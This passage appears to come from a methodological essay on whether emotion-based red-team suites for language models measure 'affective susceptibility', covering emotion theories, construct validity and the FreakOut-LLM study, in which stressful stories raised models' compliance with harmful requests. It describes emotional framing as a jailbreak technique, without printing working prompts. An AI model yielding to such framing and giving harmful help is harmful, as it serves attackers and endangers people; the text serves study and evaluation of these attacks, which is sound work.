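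Barrett replied that emotions are real in the way money is real. Pieces of paper become money because people agree to treat them as money, and no physical test of the paper would reveal that agreement. She added that Adolphs's criterion also relies on human judgement, since one scientist may see a motionless animal as fearful and another as confused and vigilant. By the end of the debate, Adolphs admitted that he did not know how to identify the "correct" function of an emotion.

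The reply explains how a word can be useful even if its instances share no feature, but it leaves the theory with few firm predictions about what an instance of fear will do. Likewise, readers may agree that every prompt in a set expresses fear, but that is no reason to expect all the prompts to affect a model in the same way.

Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, objects that Barrett relies too heavily on bodily sensation and leaves out rewards and punishers. He defines an emotion as a state that is produced by rewards and punishers and gives a person goals to act on. Barrett and Lida do list goals and reward among the mental features that an instance of emotion can have, but they don't define emotion by these features, as Rolls does.

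### The role of emotion words

If the instances of an emotion differ so much, children need some way to learn that they belong together. Barrett says children learn this because adults use the same word for these instances. A parent may call a child scared when she cries, clings, hides or hits someone, and the child learns to treat these episodes as similar although they look different. Frye and Lindquist quote the psychologist William Hunt, who concluded in 1941 that the only universal element in emotional situations was "a common term of report", such as the word "fear".

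If words help to form the categories, speakers of different languages should divide up emotion somewhat differently. Russell gives several examples in his interview with Scarantino. Tahitian has no word that translates as "sad". The Baining people of Papua New Guinea have *awumbuk*, a mixture of sadness, tiredness and boredom after guests leave. Japanese has *amae*, a pleasant childlike dependence on someone in authority. These examples show that English categories are not inevitable. But a few striking words are weak evidence about languages in general, and people can feel something they have no word for.

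Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues made a much broader comparison in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019). They studied colexification, the use of one word for two concepts, in 2,474 languages from 20 language families. For example, one Persian word covers both grief and regret, and a word in Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, covers both grief and anxiety. Concepts that often share a word are probably close in meaning, so the researchers used these overlaps to build a network of 24 emotion concepts for each language family and then compared the networks.

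The networks differed considerably between language families, and families that were geographically close had more similar networks. Emotion words listed in dictionaries as translations of each other may therefore be related in meaning to different concepts. But in every family, valence and arousal were the main dimensions separating the concepts.

This finding supports Russell's two dimensions as a widespread feature of emotion vocabulary, and the constructionist claim that finer categories vary with culture. It is weaker evidence about emotions themselves, because the study measures how people name them. A language may have one word for grief and regret even though its speakers easily tell the two apart. Basic emotion theorists can accept that names vary and still hold that the underlying states do not.

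How emotions are named matters for language models. If a model is trained mostly on English, most of the emotion categories in its training data are English ones. If a tester translates a set of "fear" prompts into another language, the translation may cover a different range of meanings, and a change in score might reflect that difference.

### Emotions as patterns of appraisal

One event can produce different emotions in different people, and appraisal theories explain this by how each person evaluates the event. The woman on the street judges that the figure is dangerous, that she can't be sure what will happen and that she has little control over it, a combination typical of fear. If she recognises a neighbour who is deliberately trying to scare her, she is certain of what is happening and has someone to blame, so she may become angry. If she recognises a friend, the threat disappears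 and she feels relief.

Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth tested this idea in 1985. They asked 16 students to recall experiences of 15 emotions and rate how they had seen each situation. The answers varied along six dimensions: pleasantness, anticipated effort, certainty, attention, responsibility (their own or someone else's) and how much circumstances controlled the situation. Fear and anger were both unpleasant, but fear was associated with uncertainty and anger with holding someone else responsible. Appraisal theory can therefore separate fear from anger, which the two-dimensional account struggled to do.

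Klaus Scherer's version describes how the evaluations unfold over time. A person first checks whether an event is relevant, for example because it is sudden or affects a goal. They then check its consequences, whether they can cope, and whether it violates personal or social standards. Each result changes the person's body, expression and readiness to act, and the checks repeat as the situation develops. When the woman sees an open shop nearby, she may judge that she can cope after all, and her fear will change even though the figure has not moved. Scherer does not limit the number of possible emotions, and he treats words such as "fear" and "anger" as names for patterns that occur especially often.

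It is hard to show that the evaluations cause the emotion. The students in the 1985 study already knew which emotion they were describing, so they may have reported what the word "fear" usually implies. Barrett and Lida likewise treat appraisals as descriptions of how someone experiences a situation. People also fear things they know are harmless, such as Alice's spider, which is hard to explain if fear comes from a judgement of danger.

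Appraisal theorists reply that many evaluations are automatic and can conflict with what a person believes on reflection. Alice can register the spider as a threat before she remembers that it is harmless. That is plausible, but the explanation is circular if the only evidence for the automatic evaluation is the fear itself. Appraisal theorists can give a better reply by testing whether changing the evaluation changes the emotion. Experimenters can do this by giving people different information about the same event, although they can't be certain that each person evaluates the information as intended.

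A prompt is easier to control, because a tester can write the evaluation into the text without knowing what anyone felt. One version can describe a danger the writer can escape, and another the same danger with no way out.

Appraisal theory complicates the comparison that defines affective susceptibility, between a fearful text and a calm text with the same danger and urgency. If fear consists largely of judging that a danger is near and hard to control, the calm text already contains much of the fear. Finding no difference would then show that frightened expression adds nothing, but the judgments in both texts might still have a strong effect. A tester who describes danger and urgency as confounds has therefore taken a position on what emotion is, and should state it.

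### What each theory predicts for a red-team suite

Psychologists devised these theories to explain people, so applying them to a red-team suite requires assuming that a model trained on human text has learned patterns in how people write about emotion. The predictions below concern how such a model handles emotion *concepts*. Results on models can't settle what human emotion is, because people write as if fear and anger were distinct forces, and a model could reproduce that distinction even if the distinction is mistaken.

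| Question | Basic emotions | Valence and arousal alone | Constructed emotion | Appraisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prompts with one emotion label act alike? | Largely, because they express the same emotion | Only if they match in valence and arousal | Not in general, because instances vary with the situation | Only if they convey the same evaluations |
| Should anger and fear differ? | Yes, fairly consistently | No, if both dimensions match | In some situations and not in others | Yes, where blame, certainty or control differ |
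| Should intensity matter? | Yes, as a stronger or weaker form of the same effect | Yes, as distance from a neutral state | Possibly, but with no fixed direction | Yes, depending on which evaluation becomes stronger |
| Should context reverse the effect? | Rarely | Only by changing valence or arousal | Often | Yes, when it changes a key evaluation |

The column for valence and arousal describes the strict two-dimensional account, which Russell himself considers incomplete. This account is still worth testing because it makes the riskiest prediction in the table. Suppose readers rate a set of angry prompts and a set of fearful prompts as equally unpleasant and equally agitated. If a model still complies with harmful requests at clearly different rates for the two sets, two dimensions are not enough to explain its behaviour. The result would not show which other theory is right, since the sets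 might differ in blame, control or something unrelated to emotion.

To test basic emotion theory against appraisal theory, one would have to vary the prompts within a single emotion label. Suppose the fear prompts have an attack success rate of 18%. The rate could be close to 18% for every kind of fear, or it could be 30% for the half of the prompts that describe an immediate danger and 6% for the half that describe worry about an exam. We would expect something like the even result under basic emotion theory and something like the split under appraisal theory, because the two kinds of fear differ in urgency and control. A test suite that publishes only the average for each emotion can't distinguish these two results.

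The split would also fit the theory of constructed emotion, but so would many other results. A stricter test of that theory would require predicting in advance which situations should make fearful prompts have similar effects and which should reverse their effect. Appraisal theory makes such predictions easier because it specifies which evaluations should matter. If adding a safe way out to fearful prompts changed compliance in the predicted direction across many different wordings, that would be better evidence for an effect of appraised control than a high "fear" score could be.

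## What evidence would show that a test measures affective susceptibility?

Nobody can observe affective susceptibility directly, so testers have to infer it from a model's replies. Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, and since the 1950s they have argued about what justifies such an inference. Their answers differ enough that the same suite of emotion-based tests could meet one standard and fail another.

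### A network of expected relations

An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle can check whether the scores predict good work without needing to know what the puzzle measures. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discussed a harder case, where no outcome or body of content fully defines the quality the tester wants to measure. They called such a quality a construct.

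Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for a tester who only wants to predict sweating, but one who says that X measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. In their example, scores on X also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), and patients with a diagnosed anxiety state have the highest average. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

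A theory of anxiety ties these findings together. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a "nomological network", a set of laws connecting constructs with one another and with things people can observe. The case for the test gets stronger as more of the theory's predictions, and more varied ones, come true. When a prediction fails, the test may be poor, the theory wrong, or the experiment badly designed. A researcher who then revises the theory needs new data to check the revision.

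This method works only if people accept roughly the same theory. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Emotion suites have the same problem. If every fear prompt in a suite raises compliance by about the same amount, a basic emotion theorist will count that as support for the suite, but a constructionist won't.

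Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Scores and their uses

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) defines validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions people base on a score. On this view, a score can be good enough for one purpose but not another.

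Messick described two main ways for a test to go wrong. It can leave out important parts of the construct ("construct underrepresentation"), or its scores can reflect something else ("construct-irrelevant variance"). For example, a test of subject knowledge might use such difficult language that poor readers get low marks. A fear condition that included only panic about physical danger would leave out most kinds of fear. If its prompts were also much longer than the neutral ones, the scores would partly reflect length.

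He also counted the consequences of testing as evidence about validity, but only counted a bad outcome against a test if it came from a flaw in the test. Suppose a developer sees a high fear score and trains the model to refuse more often when users sound frightened, and the model then refuses to answer frightened people's harmless medical questions. If the suite contained no harmless requests, that omission helped to cause the harm. If the suite reported refusals of both harmful and harmless requests and the developer accepted the trade-off, the harm came from the developer's decision.

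### A property that causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much shorter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They wanted researchers to spend less time correlating attributes with one another and more time studying how the attribute affects the scores.

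*Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) distinguishes validity from validation, much as one distinguishes truth from verification. A test may measure intelligence before anyone has shown that it does. The paper also shows that a claim about what a test measures can be true by definition. In classical test theory, a person's "true score" is the score one would expect that person to get on the test. If intelligence is defined as the true score on an IQ test, then the test measures intelligence perfectly, just as any other test perfectly measures its own true score. Similarly, if a red-team tester says that the fear score measures compliance with these fear prompts, the claim is true by definition and gives no information about fear.

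Latent variable theory gives a stricter account, in which an unobserved attribute is the source of the scores. In its simplest form, scores should rise with the attribute and, among models with the same level of it, should not depend systematically on anything else. Two models that are equally susceptible to fear should then have the same expected fear score, even if one is better at following long instructions.

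An ordinary experiment can show that fearful wording raises compliance in one model. To satisfy the causal condition, a suite that compares models also needs model A to score higher than model B *because* A is more susceptible to fear. A model that is close to the line between refusing and complying on many requests may respond to almost any change in wording, and so get a high fear score without responding to fear in particular.

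Whether affective susceptibility exists depends on how broadly one defines it. For a fixed set of prompts, the difference between a model's compliance with emotional text and with matched calm text exists, though it may be zero. A general susceptibility that shows up across wordings, tasks and emotions may not exist, but researchers who sum up a model in one number assume that it does.

### How the verdicts can differ

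A hypothetical test suite gives each of ten models a fear score. The scores agree closely with those from a second fear suite, rise when the fear is more intense, and are unrelated to the models' size. In this example, nobody has studied why the prompts work.

By Cronbach and Meehl's standard, the suite has made a respectable start, since several varied predictions have come true. Messick would ask what people plan to do with the scores. The scores might justify choosing some prompts for closer study, but hardly blocking a model's release. For Borsboom and his colleagues, the suite is valid only if susceptibility to fear produces the scores. Both suites might express fear through urgent deadlines, for example, and the correlations would look the same if the models were responding only to the urgency.

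The verdicts would also differ for a new suite that happened to measure susceptibility to fear but that nobody had checked. It would be valid on Borsboom's definition, but nobody would yet have grounds to rely on it, which is the concern of both Cronbach and Meehl and Messick.

Borsboom's definition comes closest to addressing what most readers of a fear score want to know: whether emotion causes the result. Its weakness is that causes are hard to establish in people. They are easier to establish in language models, because an experimenter can repeat a request a thousand times, change one clause, or alter the model's internal activations directly. Correlations are still useful when the causal process is unknown, and how much evidence is enough depends on Messick's question of how the test will be used.

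### Six claims for an emotion suite to support

Messick listed six aspects of validity, which concern a test's content, the processes behind the responses, the scoring, generalisation, relations with other measures, and consequences. They lead to roughly the following claims about a suite that is supposed to measure affective susceptibility. The table has no separate row for consequences, because they depend on how people use the scores.

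| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts carry the named emotion | Readers who haven't seen the labels recognise the intended emotion above all others | Readers find the "fear" prompts just as sad as they are fearful |
| Emotion causes the change | Calm texts with the same length, information and urgency have less effect | The calm texts have the same effect |
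| The outcome score captures unsafe behaviour | Experts agree that the replies counted as successes would help someone do harm | Many "successes" are vague or useless |
| The result generalises to new prompts | The effect holds for new requests and for wordings by other writers | The effect disappears with a new opening |
| The score relates to other measures as expected | It agrees with other tests of the same susceptibility and differs from general willingness to comply | It agrees just as well with a test of sensitivity to typing errors |
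| The categories sample the domain | Testers define the range of emotion first and then choose from it | Common emotions or situations are missing |

The outcome score needs its own validation. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) points out that harmfulness is itself a construct that cannot be observed directly, and that attack success is one way to measure it. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of a tester who defines unsafe behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". The tester could count these replies accurately without measuring anything related to safety.

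A judge model is a measuring instrument, and social scientists have begun to use language models in the same way. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) identifies 50 such measurement tasks in 27 papers from eight leading journals. The papers' researchers compared the model's output with a reference standard, most often human labels, for 39 of the tasks, and reported no validation for eight. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one kind, and some comparisons used very small samples, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. In an emotion suite, testers should also check the judge separately in each emotion condition, because good overall agreement with people can hide errors confined to one condition.

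Generalising to new prompts is harder than the number of prompts suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction for prompts that come in families:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the average number per family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If 100 fear prompts use only four openings, with 25 requests each, and ρ is a modest 0.1, they carry about as much information as 29 independent prompts.

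Testers also need to say which prompts they want to generalise to. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks. Similarly, results from a suite written to imitate attackers who fake distress may not generalise well to people who are really distressed.

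*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of how well the Beck Depression Inventory, a widely used questionnaire, sampled its domain, as defined by the official diagnostic criteria of the time. The questionnaire covered six of the nine criteria well and two in part, and left out agitation. The check was possible because psychiatrists had an agreed list of criteria, but psychologists have no such list for emotion. Anyone who designs a test suite must therefore choose a theory of emotion before they can say what the suite leaves out.

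### How often benchmark developers provide the evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing and comparing models. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out more. A team of 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

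The reviewers answered 21 questions about each article. The questions covered how the developers defined the quality they wanted to measure (the "phenomenon"), which tasks they chose, where the task items came from, how they scored responses, and what evidence they gave that the scores measured the phenomenon.

Almost every article was weak in at least one area. Most (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they measured, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, which had targets such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Developers reused data from earlier benchmarks in 42.6% of cases. They relied entirely on readily available data in 12.3% of cases and partly in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% of articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) gave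 evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena.

Bean and colleagues recommend that developers:

1. define the phenomenon precisely, and say what the definition leaves out;
2. measure only the phenomenon, controlling for unrelated demands such as a strict answer format;
3. choose representative items, including changes of wording to which models are known to be sensitive;
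4. explain the limitations of any data they reuse;
5. check whether models met the items in training, and keep some items private;
6. justify the sample size and report uncertainty;
7. analyse errors, to see whether something other than the phenomenon explains them;
8. give reasons for thinking that the benchmark measures the phenomenon, and compare it with similar ones.

The harmful requests in both the speech test and the stress-story test come from AdvBench, which is public. Models may have learned to refuse those particular requests, so results could differ on new ones. Error analysis would also take little work. In the invented test where 13 requests succeeded only after a frightened opening, a tester could read the 13 replies. If most of them concerned medicines, the opening might have made the requests sound like medical emergencies.

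Bean and colleagues' review uses GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, as a worked example. They judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but ask for more clarity when people treat the scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". The same problem arises if people treat a fear score, which measures compliance with certain frightened-sounding prompts, as evidence of vulnerability to fear.

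The percentages are approximate because only 46 articles had two reviewers, whose coding agreed moderately (0.524 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also left out audio benchmarks and those that companies released without a conference paper, and it ended before most emotion suites appeared, so it describes the habits of the wider field. It also largely assessed what developers reported, and a benchmark with a poor write-up may still measure the right thing.

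### When one failure is enough

Red-teamers can object that this standard suits exams but not attacks. An examiner samples a student's knowledge to estimate the rest of it, whereas an attacker needs only one successful prompt and can keep trying until they find it. Suppose a prompt that opens by expressing fear gets a model to give usable instructions for making a poison. The developer should fix the problem whether fear or urgency caused it, and whether or not fear is a natural category. The emotion labels may only have helped the tester think of prompts that others had overlooked, but that would be enough reason to use them.

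This strong defence removes the need for most of the evidence in the table. Testers still have to show that the reply was harmful and that they can reproduce it. Kaur expresses the strength of such a finding as 1/ε, where ε is the probability of a false alarm. If ε is 5%, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model *can* produce the harmful output by 20. A run without failures barely changes those odds, because the run would probably have missed a rare failure. Requiring a full validation study before anyone reports the poison instructions would only delay the repair. Chouldechova and colleagues note that AI red-teaming traditionally sought this kind of qualitative information about weaknesses, and that testers have increasingly turned to success rates.

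Estimating how often a model fails takes different evidence from proving that it can fail. Suppose a model gives one harmful reply across 520 independent prompts, and the tester wants to know whether its true failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. The tester would expect about five harmful replies at 1%, and between two and three at 0.5%. By Kaur's figures, exactly one harmful reply is about seven times as likely at the lower rate. That reply proves the flaw exists, but getting only one suggests that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1%.

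The defence therefore supports the claim that this model gave this harmful reply to this prompt, and the warning that it could happen again. It also supports the claim that a suite of emotional prompts found failures that plain requests missed, provided testers tried the plain requests just as many times. Models can answer the same request differently on different attempts.

It does not show that a model is vulnerable to fear, that fear works better than anger, or that one model is more susceptible than another. Nor does it show that a model is safe against sad prompts, even if none of them succeeded. With no successes in 100 independent prompts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

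Even a developer who only wants to fix faults needs to know their cause. If the developer blames fear, they may train the model on frightened-sounding requests. If the cause was urgency, calm but urgent requests may still get through, and the developer may have made the model less helpful to frightened people without fixing the fault.

Testers can also justify sorting prompts by emotion without any theory of emotion. They could show that 100 attempts based on emotions find more distinct failures than 100 attempts based on unemotional changes of wording. Or they could show that the suite's scores predict how often a model fails in real conversations with distressed people. Either result would show that the suite is useful, even if something other than emotion explained why the prompts worked.

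## Is it the emotion in the prompt that changes the model's behaviour?

A frightened message usually comes with danger and urgency. Psychologists call such features confounds because they differ between the conditions of an experiment and so could also explain the result. Researchers usually address this by adding a control condition that keeps the danger and urgency but removes the emotion.

### What changes along with emotion

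The table lists seven common confounds in emotion-based tests, with a control for each.

| What comes with the emotion | How it could change the reply | Control that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion words, such as "terrified" | The model may react to the word, whatever the situation | Convey the emotion through events alone |
| Length | Extra text before a request may weaken or strengthen refusal | A neutral text of the same length |
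| Danger or violence | A violent setting may make a harmful request seem less out of place | A flat report of the same events |
| Urgency | A deadline favours a quick answer | The same deadline in a calm voice |
| Stated reasons | The user has explained why they need the answer | The same explanation without the emotion |
| Threats | The model may react to the consequence of refusing | The same consequence, stated flatly |
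| Irrelevance | Any unrelated text may distract from the request | An unrelated text without emotion |

One neutral text can't control for all of these. A paragraph about gardening may be as long as a frightened plea, but it contains no danger, deadline or reason for answering, so any of the three could still explain a difference in the model's behaviour.

When testers compare an emotional prompt only with the bare request, they can easily overlook the effect of adding irrelevant text. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023) shows why that comparison is risky. The researchers placed short texts before ambiguous questions about people. One question described a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi and asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. Nothing in the description indicated the answer, so naming either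 one counted as biased. Some of the added texts described something that causes anxiety, and others stated a fact, such as the origin of the chocolate chip cookie.

The six models in the analysis, which included GPT-4 and Claude 1, gave more biased answers after either anxious texts or factual ones, such as a history of cookies, than after no text. Controlling for the model's score on an anxiety questionnaire, anxious texts multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9 and factual texts by about 2.0, a difference well within chance. A tester who hadn't included the factual texts could have attributed the increase to anxiety.

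Coda-Forno and colleagues did find some support for an effect of anxiety. They asked for texts about being "a little", "moderately" and "very" anxious, and found that higher anxiety scores were associated with more biased answers. They also noted that asking for a fact might itself have primed the models to answer confidently when they should have said the question had no answer. Even a neutral text can affect the results, so using several different ones is safer.

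### The controls in *FreakOut-LLM*

Kuznetsov and colleagues included several of these controls in *FreakOut-LLM*, their test with stressful stories. They sent the same 520 requests to ten models after each of 13 brief texts (five stressful, six relaxing and two neutral). The models complied with 2.61% of requests after stressful text, 1.58% after neutral text and 1.81% when the request was sent alone. The 65% increase under stress is relative to neutral text. Relative to the request alone, the increase is 44% (0.80 percentage points). Nine of the ten models complied more often after stressful than after neutral text, with increases ranging from 0.08 percentage points for GPT-5 mini to 2.52 for Qwen3-8B.

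The design accounts well for text length. The neutral texts averaged 203 tokens (the word fragments that models process), close to the overall average of 200. Kuznetsov and colleagues also tested longer versions of nine texts. In a regression on the replies of the five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, the longer versions had no significant effect on compliance.

Irrelevance can't explain the result either, because the relaxing and neutral texts were just as irrelevant to the requests, and compliance after them was slightly lower than with no text. The relaxing texts were also vivid first-person narratives with bodily sensations, so that style of writing is not enough to raise compliance. No story mentioned the request, so none gave the model a reason to answer it. Because the judge model received only the request and the reply, a violent story could not directly affect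 its verdict.

The 26,000 replies in the stress condition came from only five stories, so the sample is less impressive than it looks. If one story had an unusual feature that raised compliance, sending 520 requests after it to ten models would repeat that feature's effect thousands of times. A fairer test would treat each story as one observation. This is possible for the five open-weight models because Kuznetsov and colleagues published their results for each text.

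Compliance ranged from 3.23% to 4.19% after the five brief stressful stories and from 1.96% to 2.73% after the eight other brief texts, so the two groups don't overlap. If the labels made no difference, the chance of the five stressful stories ranking highest among the 13 texts would be 1 in 1,287. Most of that statistical strength comes from including the relaxing texts, because the chance would be 1 in 21 if the stressful stories were compared with only the two neutral texts. The longer versions overlap slightly, with compliance of 2.85% after a stressful story about a desert patrol and 3.04% after a relaxing one about an autumn walk.

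This is good evidence that something about the stressful stories raises compliance with harmful requests. Kuznetsov and colleagues sent no harmless requests, so the stories may also have made the models more willing to answer requests in general.

### Distress or danger?

The stories come from *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment on GPT-4's answers to an anxiety questionnaire. The researchers started with a first-person account of a traumatic military experience, of a kind used to train psychologists and psychiatrists. GPT-4 drafted versions with different events, and two of the researchers edited them to match in style and length.

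Matching the stories makes them easy to compare with one another, but also closer to five versions of one text than to a sample of stressful writing. The one-in-1,287 calculation treats them as independent. Under Kaur's correction for families of prompts, five stories whose results had a correlation of 0.5 would count as fewer than two independent stories.

All five stories also involve physical danger. The table shows the compliance rate after each story in the five open-weight models, and the anxiety score (on a scale from 20 to 80) that Ben-Zion and colleagues recorded for GPT-4 after the same story.

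| Story | Compliance, brief version | Compliance, long version | GPT-4 anxiety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat ambush | 4.19% | 4.54% | 65.0 |
| Attack by a stranger | 4.12% | 3.42% | 63.6 |
| Hurricane | 3.77% | 3.23% | 71.4 |
| Highway collision | 3.69% | 3.73% | 61.6 |
| Desert patrol | 3.23% | 2.85% | 77.2 |

Compliance also rose after the texts about the hurricane and the collision, so the effect doesn't require human violence. But nobody is in danger in the neutral texts about a legislature and a vacuum cleaner, so comparing stressful text with neutral text also compares danger with safety.

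The danger in the stories could change the model's behaviour even without the emotion. The requests in AdvBench are about causing harm, and a story full of injury and threat may make them seem less out of place. One mechanism Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest is that the stories shift the model's attention towards threat-related concepts. That mechanism would also apply to an unemotional account of the collision, such as an insurance report.

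To separate the two explanations, testers would need texts of four kinds:

| | Someone is in physical danger | Nobody is in physical danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Distressed telling** | A frightened account of a hurricane | A grieving account of a divorce |
| **Flat telling** | A weather service's report of the same hurricane | Instructions for a vacuum cleaner |

*FreakOut-LLM* has texts only in the top left and bottom right cells. Suppose compliance was 3.8% after the frightened account and 2.4% after the vacuum cleaner instructions, which are roughly the averages in the open-weight models. If compliance was also 3.8% after the weather report and 2.4% after the divorce text, danger would be the better explanation. If those last two results were reversed, distress would be the better explanation. If compliance rose only when danger and distress occurred together, both would be necessary.

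An appraisal theorist would count the weather report as partly emotional, but that affects what the result is called more than how it can be used. A developer would still learn whether to test models on calm reports of danger, on all kinds of distress, or on both.

The relaxing stories are pleasant and calm, whereas the stressful ones are unpleasant and agitated, so the two sets differ in both valence and arousal. Even if emotion caused the effect, comparing them can't show whether fear, unpleasantness or agitation was responsible. That would require texts that combine valence and arousal differently, such as a story about winning a race, which would be pleasant and agitated, and one about quiet grief, which would be unpleasant and calm.

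### What the questionnaires add

Kuznetsov and colleagues can answer the objection that danger alone explains their result, because they also measured the "psychological state" each text induced. Experimenters call this a manipulation check. In a study of people, they might ask participants how afraid they feel after watching a film meant to frighten them. If the participants are not afraid, the study has not tested the effect of fear.

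The team used five questionnaires designed for people, covering general anxiety, depression, stress overload, momentary anxiety and "sense of coherence", a form of resilience. They placed each text before a question and calculated the probability the model gave each possible answer, rather than asking the model to fill in the questionnaire. This required access to the models' probabilities, so they could do it only for the five open-weight models. They then compared the average scores with compliance across 22 texts, counting brief and long versions separately.

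All five questionnaires had a correlation with compliance of at least 0.70 in size, and Kuznetsov and colleagues concluded that vulnerability "operates through a consistent mechanism rather than incidental prompt variation". Their published scores also make it possible to calculate the correlations separately for stressful texts and for the others:

| Questionnaire | All 22 texts | 10 stressful texts | 12 other texts |
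|---|---|---|---|
| General anxiety | 0.71 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Depression | 0.75 | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| Stress overload | 0.75 | −0.08 | −0.56 |
| Momentary anxiety | 0.71 | −0.78 | −0.73 |
| Sense of coherence | −0.70 | −0.06 | 0.50 |

The strong overall correlations come from the difference between the stressful texts and the others. The stressful texts average a stress-overload score of 0.87 and a compliance rate of 3.68%, while the other texts average −0.67 and 2.49%. Within each group, texts with higher distress scores do not have higher compliance.

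Anything else that separates the two groups will produce the same kind of correlation. For example, if we ignore the questionnaires and score each text 1 if it puts someone in physical danger and 0 if it doesn't, the correlation with compliance across the 22 texts is 0.83, higher than for any of the questionnaires. This doesn't prove danger is the cause, because the ten texts that score 1 are the same ten labelled "stressful". But it does mean the questionnaire scores predict compliance no better than the labels the texts already had.

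The negative correlations within the groups are also uncertain. The ten stressful rows are five stories in two lengths, and their momentary-anxiety scores cover a narrow range. Even if all ten rows were independent, a correlation of −0.08 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.58. The within-group correlations can't rule out a link between distress and compliance, but they remove the support that the overall correlations seemed to give it.

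The narrow range is a less convincing explanation for the results from the non-stressful texts. Their momentary-anxiety scores run from −0.35 down to −1.32, so some were much more calming than others. If anxiety drove compliance, the most calming texts should have had the lowest compliance rates, but they tended to have the highest. The desert patrol story is also evidence against anxiety driving compliance. It produced GPT-4's highest anxiety score in Ben-Zion and colleagues' experiment, but the lowest compliance of the five stressful stories in *FreakOut-LLM*.

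Kuznetsov and colleagues found that the most stressful story was not the most effective, and suggested that the combination of emotions matters more than their intensity. The evidence for this is thin. In the brief versions, the ambush story led to 109 harmful replies out of 2,600 and the desert patrol story to 84, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The team acknowledge that five scenarios are too few to determine how compliance depends on arousal.

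In a regression on 59,800 individual replies, scores on every questionnaire significantly predicted compliance. But the regression used these scores in place of the labels for stressful, relaxing and neutral text, so the scores could have predicted compliance only because they reflected which type of text was used. A regression that included both the label and the score would come closer to testing whether a more distressing text has a larger effect.

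The questionnaires also can't show which emotion is responsible. Kuznetsov and colleagues chose the depression questionnaire partly because depression is clinically distinct from anxiety, and argued that several measures moving together are stronger evidence than one. Across the 22 texts, however, the depression and general-anxiety scores have a correlation of 0.98. They distinguish stressful texts from the rest, but not frightening texts from sad ones. For construct validity, the scores therefore provide convergent evidence (they rise and fall together) but not discriminant evidence (they don't separate one emotion from another).

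The check therefore confirms that the stressful texts make distressed answers more likely, which is unsurprising after a first-person account of an ambush. In a more useful check, readers who haven't seen the labels would rate each text for fear, sadness, anger, danger, urgency and vividness. Testers could then choose texts that differ in fear but match on the other ratings.

### One template cannot stand for an emotion

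Many tests express each emotion in only one way, which is a more basic weakness than a poor manipulation check. Psychologists had the same problem in research on people. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) describes contradictory studies in which mock jurors trusted child witnesses less than adults, equally, or more. The witnesses in each study read from the same script, so the researchers attributed any difference to age. But most studies used only one child and one adult, so the difference could have come from other traits of those two people.

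Wells and two colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Credibility varied much more among witnesses of the same age than between age groups, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier studies had compared one particular child with one particular adult, so according to Wells and Windschitl their effective sample size was one, no matter how many jurors took part.

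They argue that this threatens construct validity as well as generalisation, because with one stimulus per category, any peculiarity of the stimulus is a confound. They also observe that the problem is easier to see when a result names the individual stimulus instead of its category. "People gave more room to a man than to a woman" sounds like a finding about gender, but it no longer does when reworded as "people gave more room to Stan than to Mary". Similarly, if a tester used only one paragraph about a hurricane to evoke fear, "the model complied more often after our paragraph about a hurricane" is a more accurate report than "the model is vulnerable to fear".

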